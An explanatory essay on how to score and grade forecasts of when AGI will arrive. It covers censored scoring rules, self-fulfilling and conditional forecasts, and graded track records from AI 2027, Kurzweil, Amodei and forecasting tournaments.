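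Scoring AI predictions only on milestones that AI has already reached favours people with short timelines. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows the same effect in a simulation of 10,000 products, for which several imaginary forecasters predicted the time to failure. One forecaster knew a good deal about each product and gave the right probabilities for what remained uncertain. Another knew just as much but expected failure too soon. After four months, about 21 percent of the products had failed. On those products alone, the forecaster who predicted early failures had the better average CRPS, 0.237 against 0.315, because the products that last longest, on which she would score badly, hadn't failed yet.

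A list of failed dates has the opposite bias, because until AGI arrives it can include only early dates. A prediction of AGI by 2026 can fail in 2027, but a prediction of 2060 can't fail for decades.

Two scores avoid both problems. One is a logarithmic score that uses the probability of what has been observed so far. While AGI is still to come at the present date *c*, the penalty is

−ln(1 − *F*(*c*)),

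the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to no arrival by now. If AGI arrives before the scoring date, the penalty is −ln of the probability she gave to the year of arrival. The other is the ranked score with the sum stopped at *c*, so that later years don't count whether or not AGI has arrived.

To try them out, suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each assume a constant hazard from 2027 to 2030, which works out to about 26, 10 and 1.3 percent a year respectively.

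| Forecaster | Logarithmic, no AGI by end of 2028 | Ranked to 2028, no AGI by then | Logarithmic, AGI arrives in 2029 | Ranked to 2030, AGI arrives in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.60 | 0.27 | 1.95 | 0.53 |
| Ben | 0.22 | 0.05 | 2.50 | 0.99 |
| Carla | 0.03 | 0.001 | 4.39 | 1.83 |

Ana's log score of 0.60, for example, is −ln 0.548, because she gave a 54.8 percent chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2028. Her ranked score of 0.27 is 0.26² + 0.452², the sum of the squares of her probabilities that AGI would arrive by the end of 2027 and by the end of 2028.

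As long as AGI hasn't arrived, whoever gave it the lowest chance leads on both scores, and a person who said it would never come has a perfect record. The low chance that puts Carla ahead now will count against her if AGI arrives in 2029, so this isn't a flaw in the scores. But while an interim ranking can show how much the probability Ana put on the early years has hurt her score so far, it can't show that Carla was wise.

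*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the logarithmic version is proper for censored outcomes, and *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) proves that it is strictly proper when the time of the event is independent of the time observation stops. For a fixed stopping date, Taggart and colleagues show, as a special case of an earlier theorem, that both scores reward honest probabilities up to that date. Neither score gives an incentive either way for probabilities after that date. Halving the made-up forecaster's hazard after 2030 moves her median by seven years but does not change any score that stops at the end of 2030.

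The cut-off is easy to get wrong. *Countdown Regression* proposed a version of the ranked score that stops at the present date if the event hasn't happened but counts all future years if it has. The paper called this version proper, but both later papers on censored scores showed that it isn't. Suppose judges use it to score the made-up forecaster at the end of 2030. If AGI arrives in 2029, she scores 6.1, of which 5.1 comes from years after 2030. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, those years aren't counted. She would therefore do better to pretend to be certain that AGI will come by the end of 2031. Her score after an arrival in 2029 would fall to 1.0, and pretending wouldn't make her score worse if 2030 ended without AGI.

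The scoring date also has to be independent of the outcome. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) extend these scores to stopping dates that vary at random, but they assume that the stopping date carries no information about when the event will happen beyond what the forecaster already knew. Critics who score a forecast whenever a famous predicted date has just passed without AGI break this assumption, because their choice of scoring date depends on AGI not having arrived. Fixing the scoring dates in advance, such as every 31 December, avoids this problem.

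Some forecasts that give only a year can also be scored before AGI arrives. For a median, the judge moves any forecast or outcome later than the cut-off date back to that date, then takes the absolute difference between them. If AGI has not arrived by a cut-off at the end of 2030, Kokotajlo's median of mid-2029 will have an error of a year and a half so far, while Lifland's mid-2033 and a median of 2060 will both have none. Other quantiles work in the same way.

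Taggart and colleagues prove that no such method exists for the mean. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 90 percent chance of arriving in 2027 and a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2037, and another replaces 2037 with 2047. Their means are 2028 and 2029. Both give the same probabilities to events up to the end of 2030, so a score that uses only those events has the same best answer for both forecasters and can't reward 2028 from one and 2029 from the other.

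### Fourteen to one, or three to one

Once the outcome is known, the ratio of the probabilities Ana and Carla gave it shows how strongly it supports one forecaster over the other. If AGI arrives by the end of 2030, the ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.05, which favours Ana by 14 to 1. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.30, which favours Carla by about 3 to 1. The difference between their logarithmic scores is the logarithm of this ratio (2.64 is ln 14), which is a good reason to prefer that score when comparing two people on one event.

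Suppose a reader initially thinks Carla's view is ten times as plausible as Ana's. If AGI arrives by 2030, she should switch to favouring Ana, but only by 14 to 10. If she instead starts out favouring Ana by ten to one and AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, she should still favour Ana by about three to one. The outcome matters even less when two forecasters' probabilities are closer together. If AGI doesn't arrive, for example, that favours Carla over Ben by less than 1.5 to 1.

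Real forecasts are often even closer together. For AGI by the end of 2028, Critch gave 75 percent and Legg gave 50 percent. Even if they had meant the same event, its arrival would favour Critch by only 1.5 to 1, and its absence would favour Legg by only 2 to 1. Neither outcome would justify much change in anyone's opinion of either man.

The usual way to strengthen weak evidence is to collect more of it. Four independent outcomes that each favoured Carla by a little over 3 to 1 would together favour her by 100 to 1. Taggart and colleagues compared two systems that forecast when an Australian river would flood, using 665 occasions and eight locations. In more than 81 percent of cases the river didn't reach even minor flood level within the seven days of the forecast, but they could still tell the systems apart. The better system's average score for minor floods was 3.3 hours against 3.7,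 and a difference that large would have come up by chance about 3 percent of the time if the systems were equally good. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be compared over many cases like this, because its arrival is a single event.

For the same reason, nobody can measure a forecaster's *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen, from AGI's arrival alone. Checking whether events to which Ana gives 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time takes many such events. With a hundred independent ones, the observed share would typically be within about five percentage points of the true rate. With one event, the share can only be 0 or 100 percent. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI is a one-time event with no resolved forecasts, so nobody can yet judge forecasters by their accuracy on it. Even once the forecasts resolve, a forecaster's probabilities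 for ten different deadlines won't provide ten independent tests, because one date of arrival settles all of them.

When many people forecast a date, most of those who name the right year may have been lucky. Suppose AGI arrives in one of the thirty years from 2027 to 2056, and 300 people each forecast the year. Three of them have a method that finds the right year half the time, and the other 297 pick one of the thirty at random. On average, about ten of the 297 and one or two of the three will name the right year. A person who named the right year would then have only about a 13 percent chance of being one of the three with the method.

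Journalists will interview the people who named the right year and not the hundreds who didn't. A fairer test would pick the forecasters before the outcome is known and report all their scores. If a forecaster said that AGI would come in 2030 because language models would learn to do research, and it came that year by a quite different route, the forecaster deserves less credit than the score suggests.

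### A forecast that changes the outcome

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that a forecast does not change the chance of the event it predicts. This is true of weather forecasts but may not be true of AGI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic dates attract money and talent that can speed up development, and that pessimistic dates can reduce investment.

Their example is Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a chip. It began as an observation, and the semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its plans. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't keep up with that pace.

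A proper score can stop rewarding honesty if a forecaster has enough influence on the outcome. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2030 is 20 percent if a very influential forecaster says 0, and rises by half a percentage point for every point she states. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 40 percent, since 20 + 40 ÷ 2 = 40. Her expected Brier score for saying 40 is 0.24. If she says 0 instead, she can expect a better score of 0.20, even though she knows the chance will be 20 percent. This is because her lower forecast makes AGI less likely, and an unlikely event is easier to score well on.

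These numbers exaggerate how much anyone can change the outcome by stating a forecast. If the chance is instead 30 percent when she forecasts 0 percent and 32 percent when she forecasts 100 percent, the forecast that equals the chance it produces is 30.6 percent, and the one with the best expected score is 30.2 percent. For most forecasters the effect is small enough to ignore.

Company heads are the exception, because they can affect the outcome by what they do as well as what they say. If Altman names a date and OpenAI builds AGI by then, he may have shown that he can run a company rather than that he can forecast. A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If a forecaster persuades governments that AGI is two years away and they stop it, she will score badly because they believed her. No formula can correct for this, because nobody sees what would have happened if she had kept quiet.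 Evaluators can give more weight to people who have little effect on the outcome, or collect forecasts privately and publish them only after AGI arrives or the deadline passes.

### When a pause breaks the forecast's assumption

The AI Futures Project's dates now assume no deliberate slowdown, so a government pause would excuse a miss. But if forecasters could add that assumption after a pause had begun, they could excuse every missed date. A forecast with no stated condition should therefore count as unconditional, even if a pause occurs.

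When the condition is part of the forecast, the simplest rule is to score it as usual if the condition holds and to cancel it if the condition fails. This keeps the score proper. If the condition has a chance *k* of holding, and the forecaster believes that AGI then has a chance *q*, her expected Brier score for stating *p* is

*k* × ((*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)),

which is still smallest when *p* equals *q*, provided she has no influence over the condition. The wording of the condition needs as much care as the definition of AGI. It should say, for example, whether one company's two-month halt counts, or only a legal limit that binds all the leading developers.

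A pause may also begin halfway through the forecast period, for example in 2029, after the forecaster's assumption has held for two years. A judge could still score those two years by treating the start of the pause as the point at which observation stops and using the scores for censored outcomes up to then. This works only if the timing of pauses is unrelated to AGI, but governments are most likely to step in when AGI looks close, which violates that assumption.

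The same connection makes "if there is no pause" ambiguous. Imagine 100 versions of the next four years. If everyone left the developers alone, they would build AGI by the end of 2030 in 40 of them. Governments foresee it and stop it in 30 of those 40, and never intervene in the other 60 versions. That leaves 70 versions without a pause, and AGI arrives in 10 of them. The chance of AGI is therefore 14 percent given that no pause happens, but 40 percent if governments were prevented from acting.

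Cancelling the forecast when a pause happens rewards an answer of 14 percent. A forecaster who says 40 percent has correctly answered the other question but will look far too confident. The AI Futures Project seems to mean something closer to the 40, since it describes how fast AI could advance if nobody held it back. Nobody can score that number directly, because it includes 30 versions in which AGI would have arrived by the date if governments had not stepped in. It may still be more useful to a government deciding whether to act.

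Sarma and colleagues want more conditional questions, because an official who knows that an event has a 20 percent chance still knows little about whether a given policy would change it. They suggest asking how timelines shift under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. If officials also want scores, a forecaster can give three numbers, such as a 25 percent chance of a pause before 2031, a 60 percent chance of AGI by then without a pause, and a 10 percent chance with one. Her overall chance of AGI is then 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 10 = 47.5 percent. If there is a pause but no AGI by then, the 60 percent forecast isn't scored, and her Brier scores are 0.56 for the pause and 0.01 for AGI.

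## Grading the short-term claims that come with a date

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI by 2030 yet, but forecasters who make one often make smaller predictions that can be checked much sooner. In April 2025, *AI 2027* predicted that the leading AI company's annualized revenue would be $18 billion by the end of 2025. OpenAI's reached about $20 billion.

A reader grading a forecaster's claims lists every one that events could prove wrong, including forgotten ones. She writes down what would count as success, ideally before looking at the outcome, and then grades each claim. She also asks whether someone who expects AGI much later would have predicted a different result. If not, the grade is not evidence for or against the forecaster's AGI date.

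The list is hard to draw up when forecasters write in general terms. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) advise graders to look for the most reasonable falsifiable version of a claim, without weakening or strengthening it to suit themselves. One of their examples is the philosopher Lucas, who argued that AI is impossible because a machine could never recognise the truth of a certain sentence about itself. His conclusion puts no limit on what machines can do, so no machine's performance could refute it. But the intuition behind it suggests a testable claim, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. A forecaster may disown a claim that someone else extracted, so claims she wrote herself make a better test.

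When a forecast lacks short-term claims, outsiders sometimes have to supply them. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction but criticizes the lack of intermediate ones. The post therefore sets out what would have to happen before 2027 for the prediction to be likely, and estimates about a 6 percent chance that it will come true.

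Even a claim with a number may need more detail before it can be graded. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted in 2025 that models would "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours) by mid-2026". By March 2026, METR's time horizon was at least 16 hours at 50 percent success and 3.1 hours at 80 percent. Schrittwieser didn't specify a success rate, and his prediction was right at 50 percent but wrong at 80 percent.

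### When everyone expected the result

*AI 2027* predicted that in late 2025 the leading company would train its model to follow a written document of goals and rules. This was correct, but its team admits that it was already true when the scenario came out.

Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2028 and another in 2045, and both are 99 percent sure that companies will still be using such documents at the end of 2025. When they turn out to be right, both deserve the same credit. A scenario could contain fifty correct claims like this one and provide no evidence about the date of AGI, because a claim is informative only if the two forecasters gave it different probabilities.

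Predictions of benchmark scores are good candidates for grading, to some extent. Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025 than people who expected it later. But someone who expects AGI late because she thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it may predict the same scores as someone who expects it early. Epoch AI sees disagreement over how well benchmarks track progress toward AGI as a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize. High scores can't settle that disagreement, because both sides expected them.

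### *AI 2027* at 65 percent of the predicted speed

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own claims about 2025. For each measure, it estimated a *pace of progress*, where 1 means the world moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Well behind |
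| METR's 80% time horizon | The path in a graph published with the scenario | Slower growth | 0.66 |
| The same horizon | A central path from the April 2025 model | Slightly faster growth | 1.04 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
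| AI's speed-up of AI software research | Rising through 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the authors had thought it was at the start | 0.17 |
| Computing power | Several predictions | Mostly as predicted, except perhaps the largest training run | Mostly on pace |

The time horizon has two grades because the published graph contained an error. A forecaster who publishes the wrong line should probably accept the grade for that line, since readers saw it, but the grade for the corrected line is a better test of the forecaster's model.

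Averaging the categories gave between 58 and 66 percent, depending on the method, which the authors summarised as roughly 65 percent. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84, but the authors chose not to average them directly because seven concern computing power, and they are more confident about how much of it companies will have than about what it will achieve. This reason is sensible, but the choice lowers the result by at least nine percentage points.

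The 17 percent for research speed-up is easy to misread. The newsletter Second Thoughts took it to mean that the actual speed-up was only 17 percent of the predicted one, and argued that this was the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that most of the shortfall came from starting with too high an estimate for early 2025, which they later lowered. They had published the forecast before METR's trial, in which programmers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI.

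Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the scenario had AI speeding up research by a factor of 1.2 at the start of the period and 1.5 at the end, but the true factor rose from 1 to 1.25. On a straight line between the scenario's two values, the factor reaches 1.25 after a sixth of the period, so the pace is 17 percent of what was predicted. This figure shows how far the world is behind the scenario. Measured from the corrected start, the factor rose by 0.25 instead of 0.3, a pace of 83 percent, which shows how fast the world is moving.

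The authors judged most of the claims without numbers to be on pace. They had described advertisements for AI personal assistants that few people would use, and in July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip. They had put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now think the lead was two months at most. They had also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. The chatbot Grok's "MechaHitler" episode in 2025 may count against that prediction, depending on how much of it users provoked.

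Readers of the grading noticed how much room for interpretation such claims leave. One asked how the authors could grade the size of a lead without naming the leader. The same reader questioned the authors' remark that companies now update their models frequently, having expected something like weekly retraining, and would have given that claim a B or B minus. Lifland told AXRP that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, but that he thinks specific ones are valuable even when they are unlikely.

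### From a pace to a new date

The authors convert the pace into a date by stretching the time between the scenario's starting point in April 2025 and the event:

new date = start + (scenario's date − start) ÷ pace.

In the scenario, AI takes over coding around the beginning of 2027, 1.75 years after the scenario starts. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, this would take 1.75 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 2.33 years.

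| Pace | AI takes over coding |
|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 |
| 70% | October 2027 |
| 75% | End of July 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 |

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, using 75 percent for its conversion. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the group had dropped its old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor SWE-bench result, and its computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had proved accurate. It also began to estimate the research speed-up separately for public and internal models. Without a grade for the same list of claims on both dates, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from changes in the list.

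The August review also covered claims about 2026. The authors considered their section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. They were less successful with the middle of the year. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, and the authors think they would have heard if that had happened. They estimated that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones, and the measured gap was seven months. Their largest quantitative error concerned public interest in AI. The survey they had chosen to track it showed no increase, though they believe that interest has grown and that the survey was a poor measure.

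The conversion assumes that one pace applies to the whole scenario. This clearly fails when the error is in the starting point. In the invented example, dividing 1.75 years by 0.17 would put automated coding in the middle of 2035, even though the speed-up was growing almost as fast as predicted. The pace may also change. In February the authors expected slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers. Adjusting for this moved the scenario's final year, which runs from automated coding to superintelligence, from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo gives the method little weight. In August he moved his date for an Automated Coder only one month earlier because of it.

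A more basic objection, from a reader of Second Thoughts, is that the scenario describes fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and a huge leap afterwards, so success with the ordinary part doesn't show that the leap will follow. The newsletter similarly argued that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect a slower, messier course make much the same predictions until AI is very close to AGI. Lifland answered that plenty of evidence will separate the two views before then, though it will need careful interpretation.

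He is probably right in principle. AI's speed-up of AI research should be among the best evidence, because the leap depends on it. But it is also one of the hardest things to measure. According to one reader of the grading, Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups ranging from 30 to 700 percent with Claude Opus 4.6.

### Grades from outside the team

People who grade themselves choose which claims to include and how to combine them. The AI Futures Project publishes its estimates in a spreadsheet and offers $100 to anyone who finds an error in its work. This helps, but readers still need something to compare its grades with.

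The forum post *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found the scenario about one month behind schedule. Its writer judged that everything predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. The scenario appeared in early April, so five months of predicted events took about six months, a little over 80 percent of the predicted pace. The writer adds that these early predictions were the easiest to verify. This outside grade is more favorable than the authors' own, so the comparison gives no sign that they graded themselves generously. By February, though, both Kokotajlo and Lifland expected automated coding well after 2027, and a slow pace fitted their newer views.

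FutureSearch, the forecasting company that published *AI 2027 Update* (2026), isn't fully independent, since it contributed forecasts to the original project. But its forecasters had less reason to be generous, because they hadn't expected superhuman coders until 2032, later than the scenario's own team did. A year later, *AI 2027 Update* reports an "unnerving number of parallels" and moves the date to 2031.

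The best of these parallels is about hacking. In the scenario, training a model to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws, and that this ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. As in the scenario, the company did not release the model to the public.

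In May 2027 of the scenario, the leading company sidelines or fires staff who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch draws a much looser parallel here, with the American defence secretary's decision in February 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. A federal judge blocked the designation. The target and the reason were both different, and a grader who had set criteria in advance would be unlikely to have counted it. The writer concedes that there is no way to measure how many details of a story were right.

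### Eleven predictions about 2025

jessicata, whose name is Jessica Taylor, also grades past predictions in the collection she has published every year since 2023. The latest one grades 11 predictions about 2025, made between 2023 and 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct, and she graded the other nine as false to some degree.

Eight of the nine wrong predictions overestimated AI progress. A user on X predicted a score of 75 percent by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but the highest score Taylor cites is 37.2 percent. Another predicted that the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Taylor made the ninth error herself, by expecting models to keep failing a word puzzle that they now solve. Gary Marcus made the correct prediction, that no system would manage more than four of the tasks he had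 agreed on with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

Taylor warns against drawing strong conclusions from this. People who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect a lot from AI soon, so a collection of such predictions will contain more overestimates than a random sample of opinions would.

A verdict of true or false also ignores how confident the forecaster was. One of the nine forecasters gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. It didn't happen, and Taylor marked the prediction false, though the forecaster had given a 40 percent chance of that outcome. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have got for saying 50 percent but much better than the 1 he would have got for saying 100 percent.

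### Did AI write 90 percent of the code?

The most disputed of the 11 grades is for Dario Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, which put the later deadline in September. Taylor graded it false in the relevant sense and remarked that the number of lines of code is not a relevant measure.

A commenter objected that lines are a natural measure of the amount of code, even if they are a poor measure of productivity. Taylor answered that a simple script can generate any number of lines, so a worldwide count would be uninteresting. She preferred to look at the code that big technology companies actually merge into their products, and expected AI's share of it to have been below 90 percent. The commenter largely accepted this, since Amodei had been talking about jobs and so probably meant economically useful code.

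They also considered whose code to count. Taylor linked to an evaluation according to which the forecast had failed even at Anthropic, though she hadn't checked it herself. Anthropic has special reasons to use its own product, but the commenter doubted that it was the most favourable case for the forecast, because companies that write routine software might use AI for a larger share of it. The commenter still thought Amodei was probably wrong.

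*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. If the share had passed 90 percent, Anthropic would presumably have reported that instead. So by the measure Taylor prefers, the company still seems to have been short of Amodei's number eight months after the deadline. This makes it very hard to argue that he was right about Anthropic in September 2025.

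The figure shows that Amodei was right about the direction of a very large change. But he allowed at most six months for something that took more than fourteen, so it happened at less than 43 percent of the pace he predicted. The figure can't establish what happened at other companies, and nobody outside Anthropic has checked it. It also doesn't measure how much human work the AI replaced, because an engineer may spend days specifying and checking code that she didn't write.

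### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains predictions for 2009 and 2019, so graders can check one forecaster's accuracy over ten and twenty years. Armstrong and colleagues divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them in random order. A statement counted as true if it had happened by 2011. Graders had to judge whether each statement would have been useful to someone planning ahead in 1999, not whether it looked impressive afterwards. Volunteers later graded his predictions for 2019 in a similar way, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

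| | For 2009 | For 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 172 | 105 |
| Graders | 9 | 34 |
| Individual grades | 531 | 3,078 |
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Undecided | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

One volunteer graded all 172 statements for 2009, supplying about a third of the grades, but giving every volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about one percentage point. A separate group, which did not grade the statements in random order, was harsher and rated 57 percent of them false or weakly false.

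Kurzweil's own count is far higher. He has claimed 102 correct predictions out of 108 and, in a later review, 127 out of 147, or 86 percent. The 127 include 12 that were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two late. He told Fortune (2017) that 78 percent were right to the exact year, and gave self-driving cars by 2009 as an example of a miss. Luu, who reviewed the records of several futurists, notes that people often repeat the 86 percent figure.

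Lateness can't explain the gap between Kurzweil's 86 percent and the volunteers' 42 percent, because the volunteers also allowed him two extra years. Kurzweil and the volunteers divided the book into predictions differently, which affects the score when a prediction has several parts. If two of three parts come true, one grader may call the whole prediction weakly true, another may call it false, and a third may split it up and count two successes. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil*, the forum post with the 2009 results, suggested that unclear wording also contributed to the gap. Kurzweil knows what he meant, but a grader may misread him and test a different claim.

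Armstrong and colleagues consider 42 percent impressive for predictions this specific. They think it supports his method of extending trends in computing, but that his scores for himself show he makes poor use of feedback. (Their paper also repeats the comparison of experts with non-experts that Grace traced to a misread spreadsheet, but the grades for Kurzweil don't depend on it.)

Few of these claims have much to do with the date of AGI. Of the statements about 2019, the volunteers gave their highest rating to the one that the human underclass would still be an issue. They unanimously judged false five statements about three-dimensional phone calls and convincing virtual touch. Someone who expected AGI in 2100 could have made any of these claims.

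Kurzweil's record also shows the danger of assuming that all of a forecaster's predictions will come true at the same pace. If his came true at half the speed he expected, those for 2019 would hold in 2039, and his date for a machine that passes the Turing test would move from 2029 to 2059. But in October 2025, the Metaculus forecast for a long and demanding version of that test was May 2029. He may turn out to be about right on conversation, even though he was much too early about virtual reality.

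### What Kokotajlo expected of 2026

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay describing how AI might develop over the following five years. The AI Futures Project says on its website that the essay "held up well". Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then admits some exceptions.

Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that also happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not come, and has since acknowledged that it has been less effective than he feared.

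The published grades don't fully justify the essay's reputation. Alexander helped write *AI 2027* and used the essay to introduce it, so he isn't an outside grader. Neither he nor the group's website gives a count of hits and misses. It is also hard to know how surprising the correct claims were in 2021. A grader would need to compare them with predictions made that year by well-informed people who expected AGI much later. If those people expected the same chatbots, Kokotajlo's success would show that he understood the technology, but not that his date for AGI was better than theirs.

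### Abilities came late and revenue came early

The errors don't all point the same way. In the table, "survey" means a 2025 forecasting survey by the organisation Sage, which Lifland co-founded.

| Claim | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% | Too high by 10.5 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (survey) | 88% | 81% | Too high by 7 points |
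| Humanity's Last Exam, end of 2025 (X user) | 75% | 37.2% | About twice too high |
| AI wins at Diplomacy (Kokotajlo) | 2025 | Late 2022 | Over two years too late |
| Leading company's revenue, end of 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Too low by a tenth |
| AI companies' combined revenue, 2025 (survey) | About half the outcome | About twice the forecast | Too low by half |
| Half of white-collar jobs replaced (X user) | Within six months | Did not happen | Too early |

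Forecasters tended to slightly overestimate AI's benchmark scores for 2025 and underestimate its revenue. Ajeya Cotra took the same survey in December 2024 and later reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She points out that this is the opposite of the conventional view that AI does well on tests and disappoints in practice.

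A year is too short to treat this as a rule. By early March 2026, Cotra thought her January forecast for METR's time horizon had been clearly too low. The forecasters also read the same news, so their errors on SWE-bench aren't independent.

Claims about revenue and claims about jobs also need separate grades. A company's revenue rises as soon as customers pay for a product, but employers may take years to reorganise work around it. Forecasters could therefore underestimate sales and greatly overestimate job losses in the same year. Second Thoughts calls the AI companies' revenue extremely high for such a young technology, but extremely low for systems as capable as the benchmarks suggest. For someone who defines AGI as AI that does most economically valuable work, the fast growth in sales is a reason to expect it sooner, while the absence of the expected job losses is a reason to expect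 it later.

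## Whether accuracy on short-term questions carries over to AGI dates

Between October 2022 and January 2023, two groups of people with excellent records on short-term questions estimated the chance of AGI by 2030. One group's median was 1 percent, and the other's average was 31 percent. They were forecasting somewhat different events, but that explains only part of the gap. A reader therefore can't decide which date to believe just from a forecaster's record on questions like elections or oil prices. The reader also needs to know whether the skill extends to AI and to forecasts made years or decades ahead.

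### A tournament held just before ChatGPT

The 1 percent comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 superforecasters, people chosen for an unusually accurate record on short-term questions, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The institute later merged the two kinds of team, and finally showed each merged team what the others had written. Participants could change their answers at every stage.

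The institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for distant questions it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards participants for predicting what another skilled group will answer. This gives them a reason to take care, but it does not penalize mistakes that all the groups share.

For one question, forecasters predicted when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives their median answers.

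| Group | People who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI specialists only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

With five people, the median is the middle person's answer, so the 9 percent could easily have been 4 or 15. The spread of the specialists' answers also roughly tripled over the tournament, while the spread among superforecasters shrank by 42 percent.

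The tournament's forecasters also predicted when a single "advanced AI" system would pass a set of tests. The superforecasters' median was 2060, and the AI specialists' was 2046. 80,000 Hours says the definition is the same as Metaculus's, but the tournament replaced the model-car test with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the system needs no robot. Metaculus users' median at the time was 2040, so the superforecasters' median was 20 years later even though their target was easier.

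A survey after the tournament shows how rough these forecasts were. The superforecasters' median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13 percent, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or change the world as much. That is lower than the 20.5 percent chance they had given that Bostrom would announce AGI by 2050. They may have expected Bostrom to declare AGI long before machines could replace workers, or they may never have compared the two answers, so their 1 percent for 2030 is best read as "very unlikely".

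### Samotsvety's 31 percent

Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with very good results in forecasting competitions. Samotsvety (2023) gives the AGI forecasts of eight members who met in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out. Their estimates of the chance of AGI by 2030 ranged from 20 to 40 percent and averaged 31 percent.

People often quote 28 percent instead, a figure from David Atkinson, who combined the same eight forecasts differently for a literature review by Epoch AI. He fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the odds, as he explains in a comment on Yagudin, Mann and Sempere's *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (2023). The choice of method moves the median year only from 2041 to 2043.

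Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that passes a Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and the human competitor has better general knowledge than 95 percent of people and can consult experts. Members were told to follow the spirit of this definition, not its exact wording. A system could pass in 2029 without persuading Bostrom that it was AGI, so Samotsvety's 31 percent should be somewhat higher than a forecast of his announcement.

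But the definition can't explain most of the gap. The tournament's question about advanced AI also required a system to pass a long, hostile Turing test. The superforecasters' 90 percent interval for that system began in 2035, which means they gave it about a 5 percent chance by then, while Samotsvety gave a broadly similar system a 31 percent chance by 2030. The tournament's system had to pass three other tests too, but the Turing test was probably the hardest of the four.

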